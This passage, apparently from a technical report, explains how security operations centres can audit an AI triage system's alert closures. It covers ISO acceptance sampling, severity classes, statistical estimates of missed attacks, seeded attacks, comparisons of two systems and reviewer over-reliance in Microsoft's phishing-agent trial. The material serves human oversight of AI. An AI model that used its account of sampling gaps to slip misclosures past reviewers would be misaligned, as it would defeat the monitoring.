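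The 4 may be an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 4%. Users of the ISO tables choose an AQL as a percentage, then look up the permitted number of defective items. For a sample of 20 and an AQL of 4.0, a lot passes with two defective items in the sample and fails with three.

An AQL of 4% would also explain why Expel sampled three incidents. The usual sample for a lot of two to eight items is two, but in the column for AQL 4.0 an arrow points to the next plan, which takes three items and permits no defects. The match isn't perfect, because an arrow also points to that plan for a lot of 30 investigations, but Expel reviewed five. Still, 4% is the more plausible reading because it is the only one under which the incident lot could fail.

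For the alerts, the two readings lead to very different inspections:

| Defective alerts in the lot | Passes if *c* = 4 | Passes if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 4% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10% | 96% | 68% |
| 20% | 63% | 21% |
| 30% | 24% | 4% |

Suppose a SOC mishandles one alert in ten every day for 30 days. With a limit of four, it would fail inspection about once, and the team would probably dismiss that as bad luck. With a limit of two, it would fail about ten times.

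The AQL is a limit on the average quality of a continuing process, not on each lot. ISO defines it as the "worst tolerable quality level" for that average. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a post by the American National Standards Institute, wrongly states that an AQL of 1% allows no more than one defective item in a lot of 100. ISO warns that single lots as bad as the AQL have a fairly high probability of passing. In the table above, a lot with exactly 4% defective alerts passes 96% of the time, and a lot with 10% still passes two times out of three.

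The tables are deliberately lenient, to spare a good producer from unfair rejections. In a SOC, the producer is the AI system, and the consumer is the organisation that relies on the closures, which gets less protection. Consumer protection is usually measured by the defect rate at which a lot has only a 10% chance of passing. With a sample of 20, that rate is about 24.5% for a limit of two defects and about 36% for a limit of four. A SOC can therefore conclude from a single pass only that the day's work was not very poor.

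### Severity classes

Under Expel's stated limit, a missing note and a missed attack each count as one defect. In September 2026, Bortoluzzi described a scheme designed for AI analyses that sets separate limits by severity. It first divides cases into lots by customer risk class, incident type and use case, so a phishing incident at a regulated financial company never shares a lot with a minor alert at a small manufacturer. It then sorts each error into one of three classes.

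| Class | Bortoluzzi's examples | Invented AQL | Permitted in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missed or misclassified serious incident; systematically concealed evidence; broken escalation rule | 0.25% | 0 |
| B | Reasoning that nobody can follow; undocumented correction; departure from the SOC's written procedure | 2.5% | 3 |
| C | Procedural error | 6.5% | 7 |

Bortoluzzi says only that the tolerance is very small for class A and can be much larger for class C. The AQLs in the table are an example, and the permitted numbers for them come from the ISO tables.

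A case takes the class of its worst finding. If the AI wrongly closed an alert about a break-in, gave an unclear reason and left a field blank, the case counts once, under class A. Without this rule, the two minor faults could obscure the serious one in the reviewer's record. Separate limits for each class also prevent good paperwork from offsetting a missed attack. A sample of 50 with one class A error and two class B errors fails under the limits in the table, but would pass under a single AQL of 4%, which permits five defective cases in 50.

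Adding classes makes a batch more likely to fail, because it can fail on any one of them. In the example, a batch from a process exactly at its AQL would pass class A 88% of the time, class B 96% and class C 99%. If the errors occur independently, it would pass all three about 84% of the time. A SOC that adds classes without expecting this may conclude that its AI has become worse.

A limit of zero for class A errors is also less strict than it sounds. If 2% of cases contained one, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time. Missed attacks are usually far rarer than that. In the worked example at the start of the report, 40 of 98,940 closed alerts involved an attack, and a random sample of 50 would include none of those 40 alerts 98% of the time. Samples of this size can reveal careless investigations and broken procedures, but the SOC needs much larger samples or other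 methods to estimate how many of the alerts the AI closed involved attacks.

### InfoGuard's scheme in operation

InfoGuard's SOC uses a separate application in production to sample cases for review. The application groups cases by criticality and by the type of sensor that raised them, and each group has its own review quota. Every calendar week it selects cases at random, with critical cases much more likely to be selected, and puts them in a queue, where reviewers work through a mandatory checklist. A dashboard shows the share of cases reviewed, the findings in each group, the rejection rate and the effort spent, and a history records each week's review rate.

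Sampling critical cases more heavily makes sense, but the team then can't simply pool the results. Suppose a SOC reviews 50 of its 100 critical cases in one week and finds five errors, and reviews 45 of its 900 routine cases and finds one. The pooled error rate is 6.3% (six errors in 95 reviews), but critical cases make up more than half of the sample and only a tenth of the work. Weighted by the size of each group, the estimate is (100 × 5/50 + 900 × 1/45) ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Raising the quota for critical cases the following week would increase the pooled figure even if the AI's work hadn't changed.

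A percentage quota also makes errors easier to miss in small groups. With a quota of 5%, a group of 400 cases gets 20 reviews and a group of 100 gets five. If 10% of the cases in each group are defective, reviewers have an 88% chance of finding at least one error in the larger group and a 41% chance in the smaller. The ISO tables avoid much of this problem because they call for a larger share of small lots to be sampled. At level I, they require 20 items from a lot of 500, or 4%, and 125 from a lot of 35,000, or less than 0.4%.

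The SOC should group cases by how critical they are, using something the AI can't influence, such as the importance of the affected machine or account, or the severity that the detection tool assigned before triage. If the SOC uses the AI's rating instead, an attack that the AI mistakes for routine activity ends up in the group that reviewers check least.

Bortoluzzi's article shows that a working SOC has built such a scheme for AI analyses. It gives no error rates, case numbers or counts of rejected lots, so readers cannot tell how many errors the scheme finds or whether it has improved the AI. InfoGuard also sells the monitoring service that the article recommends.

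### Tightening and relaxing the inspection

One small sample is weak evidence, so the ISO standard relies on results from a series of lots. Inspection starts at normal strictness, tightens after bad results and may loosen after good ones. The first five rows below restate the thresholds charted in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The last row comes from the final draft of the standard's 2026 edition.

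| Current inspection | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 lots rejected within 5 or fewer consecutive lots | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive lots accepted | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 lots rejected | Sampling stops until the process improves |
| Normal | A running "switching score" reaches 30 | Reduced inspection, if the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced | 1 lot rejected | Normal inspection |
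| Reduced | 10 preceding lots meet set criteria | Skip-lot inspection: 2 lots in 5, chosen at random, are still inspected |

SQC Online drew its chart for the earlier edition. The 2026 edition keeps the same transitions, and its list of main changes includes skip-lot inspection but no new thresholds for the rest. Vandenbemden, who sits on a US standards committee, wrote in April 2026 that ISO's editors had introduced several errors that needed correction, so a SOC that buys the new edition should check for a corrected version.

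The first rule makes a weak sample much more useful. With daily samples of 20 alerts and a limit of two, a lot in which 10% of the alerts are defective has a 32% chance of failing. At that defect rate, the chance of at least two failures in the first five lots, which triggers tightened inspection, is 52%. If the AI performs exactly at an AQL of 4%, that chance falls to 1.8%, so the rule rarely tightens inspection of a tolerable system. With a limit of four, a system with 10% defective alerts would trigger tightened inspection within five lots only 1.7% of the time. Misreading Expel's limit would therefore make the switching rules ineffective, as well as the daily inspection.

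Suppose tightened inspection lowers the limit from two defective alerts to one. A lot with 10% defective alerts would then pass 39% of the time instead of 68%. The AI would almost never pass five lots in a row, and it would reach its fifth rejection after about eight lots on average. Under ISO's rule, sampling ends at that point because checking a few items from such a process no longer gives adequate protection. For a SOC, the nearest equivalent is to stop the AI from closing alerts on its own until someone has fixed the fault.

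Expel varied its inspections by changing the inspection level. Peters and Hencinski advise moving from general inspection level I to level II or III when quality turns out to be poor. In the ISO standard, the level sets the sample size for a given lot, and the switching rules are separate. For a lot of 500 and an AQL of 4%, level II means a sample of 50 and a limit of five. A lot with 10% defective alerts would pass 62% of the time, almost as often as at level I, but a lot with 20% would pass only 5% of the time instead of 21%. A higher level therefore mainly helps catch very bad lots. If the team suspects a moderate decline, lowering the limit is more effective and requires no extra reviews.

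Skip-lot inspection is the riskiest part of the standard for a SOC to copy. Bortoluzzi proposes something similar, accepting some batches without inspection once quality has been stable for a long time. A machine that makes screws usually wears out gradually, but an AI system can change suddenly when the vendor updates the model or someone edits the prompt. Ten good lots from the old version are poor evidence about the new one. Since ISO's rules assume a single process, a SOC should return to normal inspection after every such change and restart its count of good lots.

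The switching rules also need a continuing series of lots, which a SOC doesn't have when it reviews a single batch, for example at the end of a product trial. For isolated lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) strongly advised users to consult the operating characteristic curves to find a plan that gives the protection they want, and referred them to ISO 2859-2, a companion standard for such lots.

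### Where the factory comparison breaks down

A factory usually inspects screws before anyone uses them. If a lot fails, the buyer can return it, or someone can check every screw and replace the defective ones. When 10% of screws are defective and 68% of lots pass, replacing the defective screws in failed lots reduces the average share of defective screws that reach the user to 0.10 × 0.68, or 6.8%. ISO calls this share the average outgoing quality.

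A SOC inspects alerts after the AI has closed them. When a lot of 500 fails on a sample of 20, the other 480 alerts are still closed, and any attacker behind one of them may already have moved to another machine or copied data. Reopening the alerts can correct the records, but it can't undo the delay. The 6.8% would apply to the corrected records, not to the harm attackers did in the meantime. How long attackers have depends on the interval between reviews, which the standard doesn't set.

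Reinvestigating 480 alerts would take 80 hours at ten minutes each. The team can start with the closures likely to share the cause of the errors found in the sample. For example, if the AI closed two alerts after searching for the wrong form of an account name, software can find every other closure in the lot that relied on the same kind of search, and analysts can reopen those first. They still need to check the remaining closures, since the sample may have missed other faults, but they can begin with those affecting the most important accounts and machines.

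For some alerts, the SOC could hold the AI's closures until a reviewer has checked a sample, as a factory holds a batch until it is inspected. This would suit low-risk groups, where a few hours' delay does little harm, but the check also matters least there. For alerts on critical systems, having an analyst approve every closure would be better than leaving a possible attack waiting for a batch to fill.

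The standard's stated purpose is to use the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots to make suppliers keep their average quality up. That pressure has no effect on a language model, so it has to fall on the vendor or on the people in the SOC who maintain the prompts and data connections. So that a rejection leads to action, the SOC should write down before the first inspection what happens when a lot fails, who has to act and when the AI loses its permission to close alerts.

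Inspection errors also matter more in a SOC than in manufacturing. A gauge can measure a screw reliably, but a reviewer has to judge whether an alert was harmless and may repeat the AI's mistake. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the defective alerts they see, a lot with 10% defective alerts looks like one with 7%. When a lot passes with no more than two defective alerts found in a sample of 20, this raises its chance of passing from 68% to 84%. Carson and Luko (2025), who serve on the quality and statistics committee of the standards body ASTM, similarly warn that the meaning of a sample with no defects depends on the sample size and on how often inspectors misclassify items.

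Carson and Luko also describe a wider move in industry from AQL inspection towards preventing defects. They consider control charts the most powerful tool for controlling a process. These charts plot results over time and mark the range of normal variation, and a SOC can make one from the samples it already draws. If the limit is two defective alerts per sample, daily samples with 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 defective alerts all pass. Five points are too few to prove that quality is declining, but a team that plots them can see the counts rising and look for a cause before a lot fails.

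## Estimating how many attacks were wrongly closed

Missed attacks are so rare that estimating their number takes far more reviews than a quality inspection does, as well as evidence from other sources.

Suppose the AI closes 9,000 alerts a day and one closure in 1,000 hides an attack, so it misses about nine attacks a day. Reviewers check a random 5% of the closures, or 450. The probability that none of the 450 hides an attack is 0.999⁴⁵⁰, or about 64%. At ten minutes a case, the reviewers would spend 75 hours on each day's sample, and on most days they would find no missed attacks.

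If one in 1,000 closed alerts is a missed attack, reviewers need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one (0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05). That is nearly a week of daily samples. Finding one would prove that the AI misses some attacks, but it wouldn't show how many.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If reviewers find no missed attacks in *n* closures, the true share of closures that hid an attack could still be well above zero. The highest share *p* that fits the result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

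After 450 clean reviews, the limit is 3/450, or 0.67%. For 9,000 closures a day, that is up to 60 missed attacks, although the true number in the example is nine. To lower the limit to one missed attack a day, the SOC would need 27,000 clean reviews, or 60 days of samples.

The rule is one-sided, so it allows a 5% risk that the true rate is above the limit. The University of York describes a two-sided version that allows only a 2.5% risk. This version replaces the 3 with about 3.7, which raises the limit for 450 clean reviews to 0.82%.

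Once reviewers have found some missed attacks, they need an interval with two ends. Tsegai and colleagues used Wilson intervals for the rates in their triage experiments. If *x* of *n* reviewed closures were missed attacks and p̂ = x/n, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The last column below applies the result to 9,000 closures a day.

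| Missed attacks found | Wilson interval | Missed attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 450 | 0 to 0.85% | 0 to 76 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.006% to 0.19% | 0.5 to 17 |
| 30 in 30,000 | 0.070% to 0.14% | 6 to 13 |

A spreadsheet can also give an exact interval, with BETA.INV(0.025, x, n−x+1) for the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x) for the upper. If *x* is zero, the lower end is zero. For one missed attack in 3,000, the exact interval runs from 0.001% to 0.19%, so the choice of method matters much less than the number of reviews. The 30,000 reviews in the last row would take 5,000 hours.

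Intezer, which sells AI triage, has its analysts review a random 5% of all alerts and validates the results weekly. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that this gives 95% confidence and a margin of error below 2%. A margin of two percentage points is far too wide for estimating missed attacks, though it may be good enough for overall accuracy. Two percent of 9,000 daily closures is 180, which is twenty times the nine missed attacks in the example.

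These intervals describe the share of closed alerts that were real attacks. To calculate a miss rate, the SOC also needs the number of attacks the AI caught. If the AI catches 21 attacks a day and misses nine, its miss rate is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. If the SOC knows only that the number missed is between 0.5 and 17 a day, the miss rate could be from about 2% to 45%.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

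A SOC can get more from the same number of reviews by dividing its closures into groups, called strata, and sampling the risky ones more heavily, as InfoGuard does with critical cases. Useful ways to group closures include alert type, the severity the detection tool assigned, the AI's stated confidence and the quality of the investigation, such as whether any search returned a record.

If group *h* contains N_h closures, and reviewers find x_h missed attacks among n_h that they chose at random, the estimated total is

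missed attacks = Σ N_h × x_h / n_h

The table uses invented results for one week of the example, with 63,000 closures and 3,000 reviews.

| Group | Closures (N_h) | Reviewed (n_h) | Missed attacks found (x_h) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search returned a record | 3,000 | 600 | 6 | 30 |
| Records found, confidence below 0.8 | 6,000 | 600 | 2 | 20 |
| Records found, confidence 0.8 or more | 54,000 | 1,800 | 1 | 30 |
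| All closures | 63,000 | 3,000 | 9 | 80 |

Without the weights, the same reviews give very different estimates. Dividing the nine missed attacks by 3,000 reviews and applying that rate to all closures gives 189, more than twice the weighted estimate. If the team had reviewed only the first group and assumed that all closures were equally bad, it would have estimated 630. If it had reported only the six missed attacks it found in that group, managers might have concluded that the AI missed six in a week. A review of suspicious cases can therefore make the AI look much worse or much better than it is, depending on how the team presents the results.

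The weighted estimate is still rough. Its standard error is

√ Σ N_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) p_h (1 − p_h)/(n_h − 1), where p_h = x_h/n_h

which comes to about 34 missed attacks. Nearly three quarters of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the largest group, where a single discovery stands for 30 missed attacks. Had the sample happened to leave that case out, the estimate would have been 50. It is tempting to stop sampling a group where reviewers almost never find anything, but 1,800 clean reviews of 54,000 closures would still leave room for about 90 missed attacks under the rule of three.

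Grouping cases by the AI's own confidence makes the estimate less precise, because reviewers sample the AI's most confident mistakes at the lowest rate. The estimate stays unbiased as long as reviewers choose cases at random within each group and apply the weights.

Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' systems, has sampled its closures in this way. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learned from analysts' past decisions on similar alerts and closed those that analysts would probably not investigate. It is a conventional machine learning model, not a language model. The system sent analysts some of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawing equal proportions from each category so that common alerts didn't crowd out rare ones. It also learned from the analysts' decisions on these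 alerts, because training it on its own closures would have reinforced its mistakes.

Over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.36%, which they say amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. They count an alert as a miss if it should have gone into an investigation, whether or not it was a confirmed attack.

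Any such estimate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on security investigations, experienced analysts detect about 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If reviewers recognise 87.5% of missed attacks, the estimate of 80 should rise to about 91. Mistakes in the other direction matter more when attacks are rare. Wrongly labelling 0.5% of harmless closures as attacks would add 15 false discoveries to the nine real ones in the table. A second analyst should therefore confirm every apparent missed attack before the team counts it.

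### Seeded cases and replayed attacks

A SOC can plant its own attacks instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up in a sample. Because it knows that every planted case is an attack, the share that the AI closes directly estimates the miss rate for attacks of that kind.

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for planting attacks in a working SOC. The tool keeps a library of recorded network traffic from different phases of an attack, combines the recordings into a complete attack and replays it on the monitored network. The analysts don't know the attack's type, timing or target. Afterwards, the tool compares their report with what it injected. Rosso and colleagues took the idea from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, which has the same difficulty testing whether it detects rare, unpredictable events.

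An experiment tested the method with 124 students, who worked as analysts on the equipment of a real university SOC. The students used either a good or a deliberately poor configuration, and the tool injected two attacks. It correctly identified the difference in detection accuracy between the configurations. Although the analysts were human, a SOC can compare an AI system's verdict with the known answer in the same way.

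For a fair test of the AI's triage, a seeded attack has to raise an alert. It also has to use local account names, addresses and software, or the AI may escalate it simply because it looks out of place.

The number of seeded cases still limits how precisely the AI's miss rate can be estimated. If the AI catches 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 24%. If it catches 190 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 3% and 9%.

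But more cases won't make up for a poor choice of attacks. Seeded cases cover only the attacks someone thought to include, and the overall result depends on the mix. In Tsegai and colleagues' replay, the best result was 68% of alerts caught for scans that look for hidden web pages and 50% for scans of the WordPress publishing software. A replay with more WordPress scans would have produced a higher miss rate from the same AI. A SOC should report the miss rate for each type of attack separately, because combining the rates requires knowing how often each type occurs in practice.

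### Looking back from a confirmed incident

When a SOC confirms an attack, it can search its closed alerts for the accounts, machines and addresses involved. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a vendor's blog post, describes how such a review can trace a break-in to its first sign and find that the AI had closed that alert as harmless. The SOC then has a real missed attack with its investigation trace, which may reveal the cause of the miss better than any seeded case.

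Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, did a search like this at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). For 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022, they looked for network alerts that involved the same addresses on the same day. The network monitoring tool had detected seven of the attacks. No network alert pointed to the other four; users discovered two of them, and other parties or tools discovered the other two. For two of the seven, the incident reports mentioned alerts that the researchers could no longer find in the logs.

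Missing logs are a serious problem for look-back searches. The centre has had 227 successful attacks since 2002, and the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. A SOC that deletes closed alerts and investigation traces after a month may lose the evidence before anyone knows to look for it.

A look-back search can't give a reliable miss rate, because the attacks that the AI closed are the least likely to be discovered. Suppose the AI catches 60 of 100 attacks and closes 40, and ten of those 40 are later discovered in other ways. The SOC then knows of 70 attacks, ten of which the AI closed, so the miss rate would appear to be 14% when it is actually 40%. The bias will usually be smaller if attacks raise several alerts, because an analyst may discover the attack through another alert. At Sophos, the events behind the missed alerts raised other alerts in all but two cases.

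### Comparing two systems

Another way to find missed attacks is to have a second triage system judge the same alerts, then have analysts review the disagreements. If one system closes an alert and the other escalates it, one of them is wrong. This review can't find attacks that both systems closed, but analysts can use the number that both caught to estimate how many there were.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have tags. For a SOC, let n₁ be the number of attacks that the first system catches, n₂ the number that the second catches, and *m* the number that both catch. If the systems make their errors independently, the second should catch the same share of the first system's attacks as of all attacks, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. The estimated total is therefore

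N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose there are 100 attacks. The first system catches 60 and the second catches 50, with 30 caught by both. The estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. Together the systems catch 80 different attacks, so both miss the other 20.

If the systems share blind spots, they will tend to catch the same attacks. With 45 in common instead of 30, the estimate falls to 60 × 50 ÷ 45, or about 67. The systems would have found 65 different attacks between them, so the team would believe that only two remained hidden, when the true number is 35. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that this kind of overlap often makes estimates too low in public health. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases. Similarly, two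 triage systems will both tend to catch the obvious attacks. If the SOC instead chose the second system because it specialises in attacks that the first one misses, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

Independent errors are a poor assumption for language models. If the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH had made their errors independently, all five would have missed about nine of the same attacks, not 26. They all used the same model, but using different models may not make the errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture, or are individually accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to only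 about 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places. None of these three papers studied alert triage, but they give a SOC little reason to assume that two AI products fail independently.

A second system that uses different evidence should be more useful. Intezer, for example, scans computers' memory as well as judging alerts. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) reports that 1.6% of the machines Intezer scanned were still compromised, although their protection software had reported that the threat was dealt with. This is the vendor's own figure, but a memory scan can find an attack that left nothing in the logs.

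Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, describe a way to avoid the assumption altogether. They wanted to count recurrences of cancer among registered patients, and existing reports covered only some of them. They therefore drew a random sample of the patients and had specialists check their records. A random sample is independent of the existing reports by design, whatever biases those reports have. If the specialists check a share ψ of the population, the estimate is

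total = cases already known + new cases in the random sample ÷ ψ

In the example with shared blind spots, the SOC already knows of 65 attacks. If reviewers check a random 10% of the alerts that both systems closed and find three more attacks, the estimate is 65 + 3 ÷ 0.10, or 95, with a standard error of about 16. That is much closer to the true 100 than the earlier estimate of 67. This is the stratified estimate again, with one group that the team checked completely and another that it sampled. The SOC should count only confirmed attacks as known, since the systems' escalations include false alarms. Even with a second system, the SOC still needs to review a random sample of the alerts that both systems closed.

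### Published figures from live SOCs

Sophos's miss rate of 1.36% is the best supported of these figures because analysts judged alerts that the system would otherwise have closed, but it doesn't carry over to other SOCs or to language models. Turcotte and colleagues also tested their method on simulated attacks from the collection that Tsegai and colleagues later used for ALERT-BENCH. It missed 9.03% of attack alerts while removing about 95% of all alerts from the queue. A SOC can lower the miss rate of such a system by having it close fewer alerts, so each of these two percentages means little without the other.

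The NCSA study gives a base rate but doesn't measure how many attacks were missed. Yang and colleagues examined 115.6 million network alerts and linked 0.01% to successful attacks. They identified those attacks from the SOC's own forensic reports, so attacks that the SOC never discovered aren't counted. The published share is also a rough guide at best, because the related alerts they list for individual attacks add up to only 1,154, or about 0.001%.

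The definition of an attack makes an even larger difference. Among the alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 27% came from attempts that failed. If a SOC counts these as attacks, the base rate rises from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than a quarter, and the miss rate will mostly measure how well the AI recognises routine scanning.

A SOC also has to decide whether to count alerts or attacks. Yang and colleagues list related alerts for five of the attacks that their network monitoring detected. One attack raised 1,101 alerts, and the other four raised 22, 18, 12 and one. A triage system that escalated only the alerts from the first attack would have missed 4.6% of the attack alerts but four of the five attacks. Reporting both rates would show this difference.

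Schonberg reports that in Intezer's study of 25 million alerts, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a detection tool had labelled low-severity or informational. Among such alerts on computers and other endpoints, 1.9% were real incidents. The two percentages aren't interchangeable, because the first is a share of incidents and the second is a share of alerts. Schonberg also estimates that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year would leave about 50 real threats uninvestigated, or about 0.01% of its alerts. At a rate of 1.9%, only about 2,600 low-severity endpoint alerts would include 50 real incidents.

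People labelled few of these cases. According to The Hacker News (2026), Intezer's AI did the triage and investigation, sent less than 2% of alerts to a human analyst and reached 98% accuracy. If the AI wrongly labelled 2% of harmless low-severity alerts as incidents, those errors alone could explain the 1.9%. The study is a reason to sample low-severity closures, but not a reliable estimate of how many involved real attacks.

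Rapid7 (2025), another security vendor, advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for a triage system that its own analysts validate. This could mean that 99.93% of the system's closures were correct, so about six of 9,000 daily closures would be wrong. It could also mean that the system closed 99.93% of harmless alerts, which would not measure missed attacks. Either way, a buyer would still need to know how many attacks the system caught and missed, and how the analysts found the missed ones.

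## How human reviewers judge a case and where they go wrong

A sample of closed alerts reveals only the missed attacks that reviewers recognise. Reviewers overlook some attacks even without AI, and many more if they see the AI's verdict first. In a Microsoft trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), professional analysts who worked without AI missed 17% of a set of malicious emails. Analysts who saw an AI agent's verdict that such emails were harmless missed 46%.

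Blind review is the simplest protection. The reviewer judges the case first and sees what the AI decided only afterwards.

### A blind review, step by step

Take the invented payroll case again, in which the AI closed the alert after searching for the wrong account name.

1. **Judge the evidence.** The reviewer opens the alert as the AI received it and searches the logs, while the AI's verdict, confidence, reasons and queries stay hidden. Hiding the verdict alone isn't enough. The AI's search for other activity had come back empty, so a reviewer who looked only at its results would probably have closed the alert too.
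2. **Record a provisional answer.** The reviewer enters "attack", "harmless" or "cannot tell", a confidence level and the record that decided the matter. The software then locks the entry.
3. **Reveal the AI output.** The reviewer reads the verdict and the investigation trace and may give a different final answer, but the first one stays on file.
4. **Complete the check sheet.** Some questions need the AI's output, such as whether each reason it gave matches a record in the trace.
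5. **Send disagreements to a second reviewer.** This person also starts from the alert and doesn't know what the first reviewer or the AI decided.

Reviewers can learn the AI's verdict in other ways. If the sample contains only closed alerts, reviewers know the AI judged them all harmless, so the SOC should mix in escalated alerts and some seeded cases. It should also remove labels such as the "False Positive" that Microsoft's agent attaches. The order of the queue can reveal the verdict too, if the software sorts suspicious cases to the top.

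Researchers who study how people use advice follow much the same order. The participant makes a prediction and states a confidence level, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 paper on advice from several AI systems, calls this a classic framework. A SOC that records both answers can tell how its reviewers respond to the AI. The table adapts definitions from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

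| First answer | AI verdict | Final answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | The reviewer caught the AI's error |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | The AI corrected the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | The reviewer ignored a good correction |

If the reviewer's first answer matches the AI's verdict, the SOC can't use the case to measure reliance, because the reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. The SOC also has to know the right answer, so it usually needs seeded cases or cases that a later investigation settled.

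*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing an AI assessment before judging a case affects accuracy. In the first of two experiments, 150 people recruited in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. About half saw an AI assessment before judging and the rest afterwards. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the testimony. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them first. The paper also describes an earlier experiment on food choices, in which people who judged first followed wrong AI advice less often, though some still did. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries of user reviews, which often changed nobody's opinion if people had already read the reviews. These participants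 weren't security analysts, so Microsoft's trial is more relevant evidence for a SOC.

### Microsoft's randomised trial

Bono recruited 167 external security analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Saw the agent's verdicts and reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | No |
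| Aware | 56 | Agent's "malicious" verdicts first | Yes |
| Blind | 59 | Agent's "malicious" verdicts first | No |

The Blind group never saw a verdict, but it worked through a queue that the agent had sorted, so its review wasn't blind in the sense used here. The Control group comes closer to the first step of a blind review.

The emails came from a random sample of 93, and expert graders found 11 of these to be malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would respond to them. For a false "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached generic reasons that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, he gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the reasons from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He planted false "malicious" verdicts in a similar way.

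Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were correct for 23 of them (four malicious and 19 harmless). The other two were planted errors, with one harmless email marked malicious and one malicious email marked not malicious. Bono told the Aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, which matched the queue exactly. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

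The headline results favour the agent. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged emails that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious emails that the analysts flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Bono calculated these gains as if the Aware group had judged only the emails that the agent called malicious, rather than all 25, and the agent's other verdicts had stood. He also used the agent's perfect record on the original 93 emails. Under those assumptions, precision has to be 100%, because an analyst can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and the agent raised none.

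When the agent's precision and recall were 80% and 20% of emails were malicious, the speedup fell to 3.1 times. At that level of agent accuracy, the F1 gain was 48%, and recall didn't differ measurably from the Control group's. In both the best and worst of these scenarios, about 83% of the speedup came from skipping emails the agent classified as harmless, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

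The results from the full queue, where the Aware group also judged the emails the agent had marked harmless, matter more for review. The table gives them all as error rates.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, planted "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
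| Harmless, planted "malicious" | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

The false "not malicious" verdict made analysts 29 percentage points more likely to miss an attack. Each analyst saw only one attack. About 26 of the 56 analysts given the false verdict missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 who were not. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 12 to 46 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

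The analysts' scrutiny of "malicious" verdicts did not measurably fall. They spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the Control group did, which Bono takes as evidence that they weren't accepting the agent's verdicts without checking them. But the interval for the six-point difference in false alarms runs from about −13 to 25 points, so the study could have missed a substantial loss of scrutiny.

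### Can analysts skip the harmless verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts need not review emails that the agent judges harmless. He argues that analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway, so the review takes time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already works this way.

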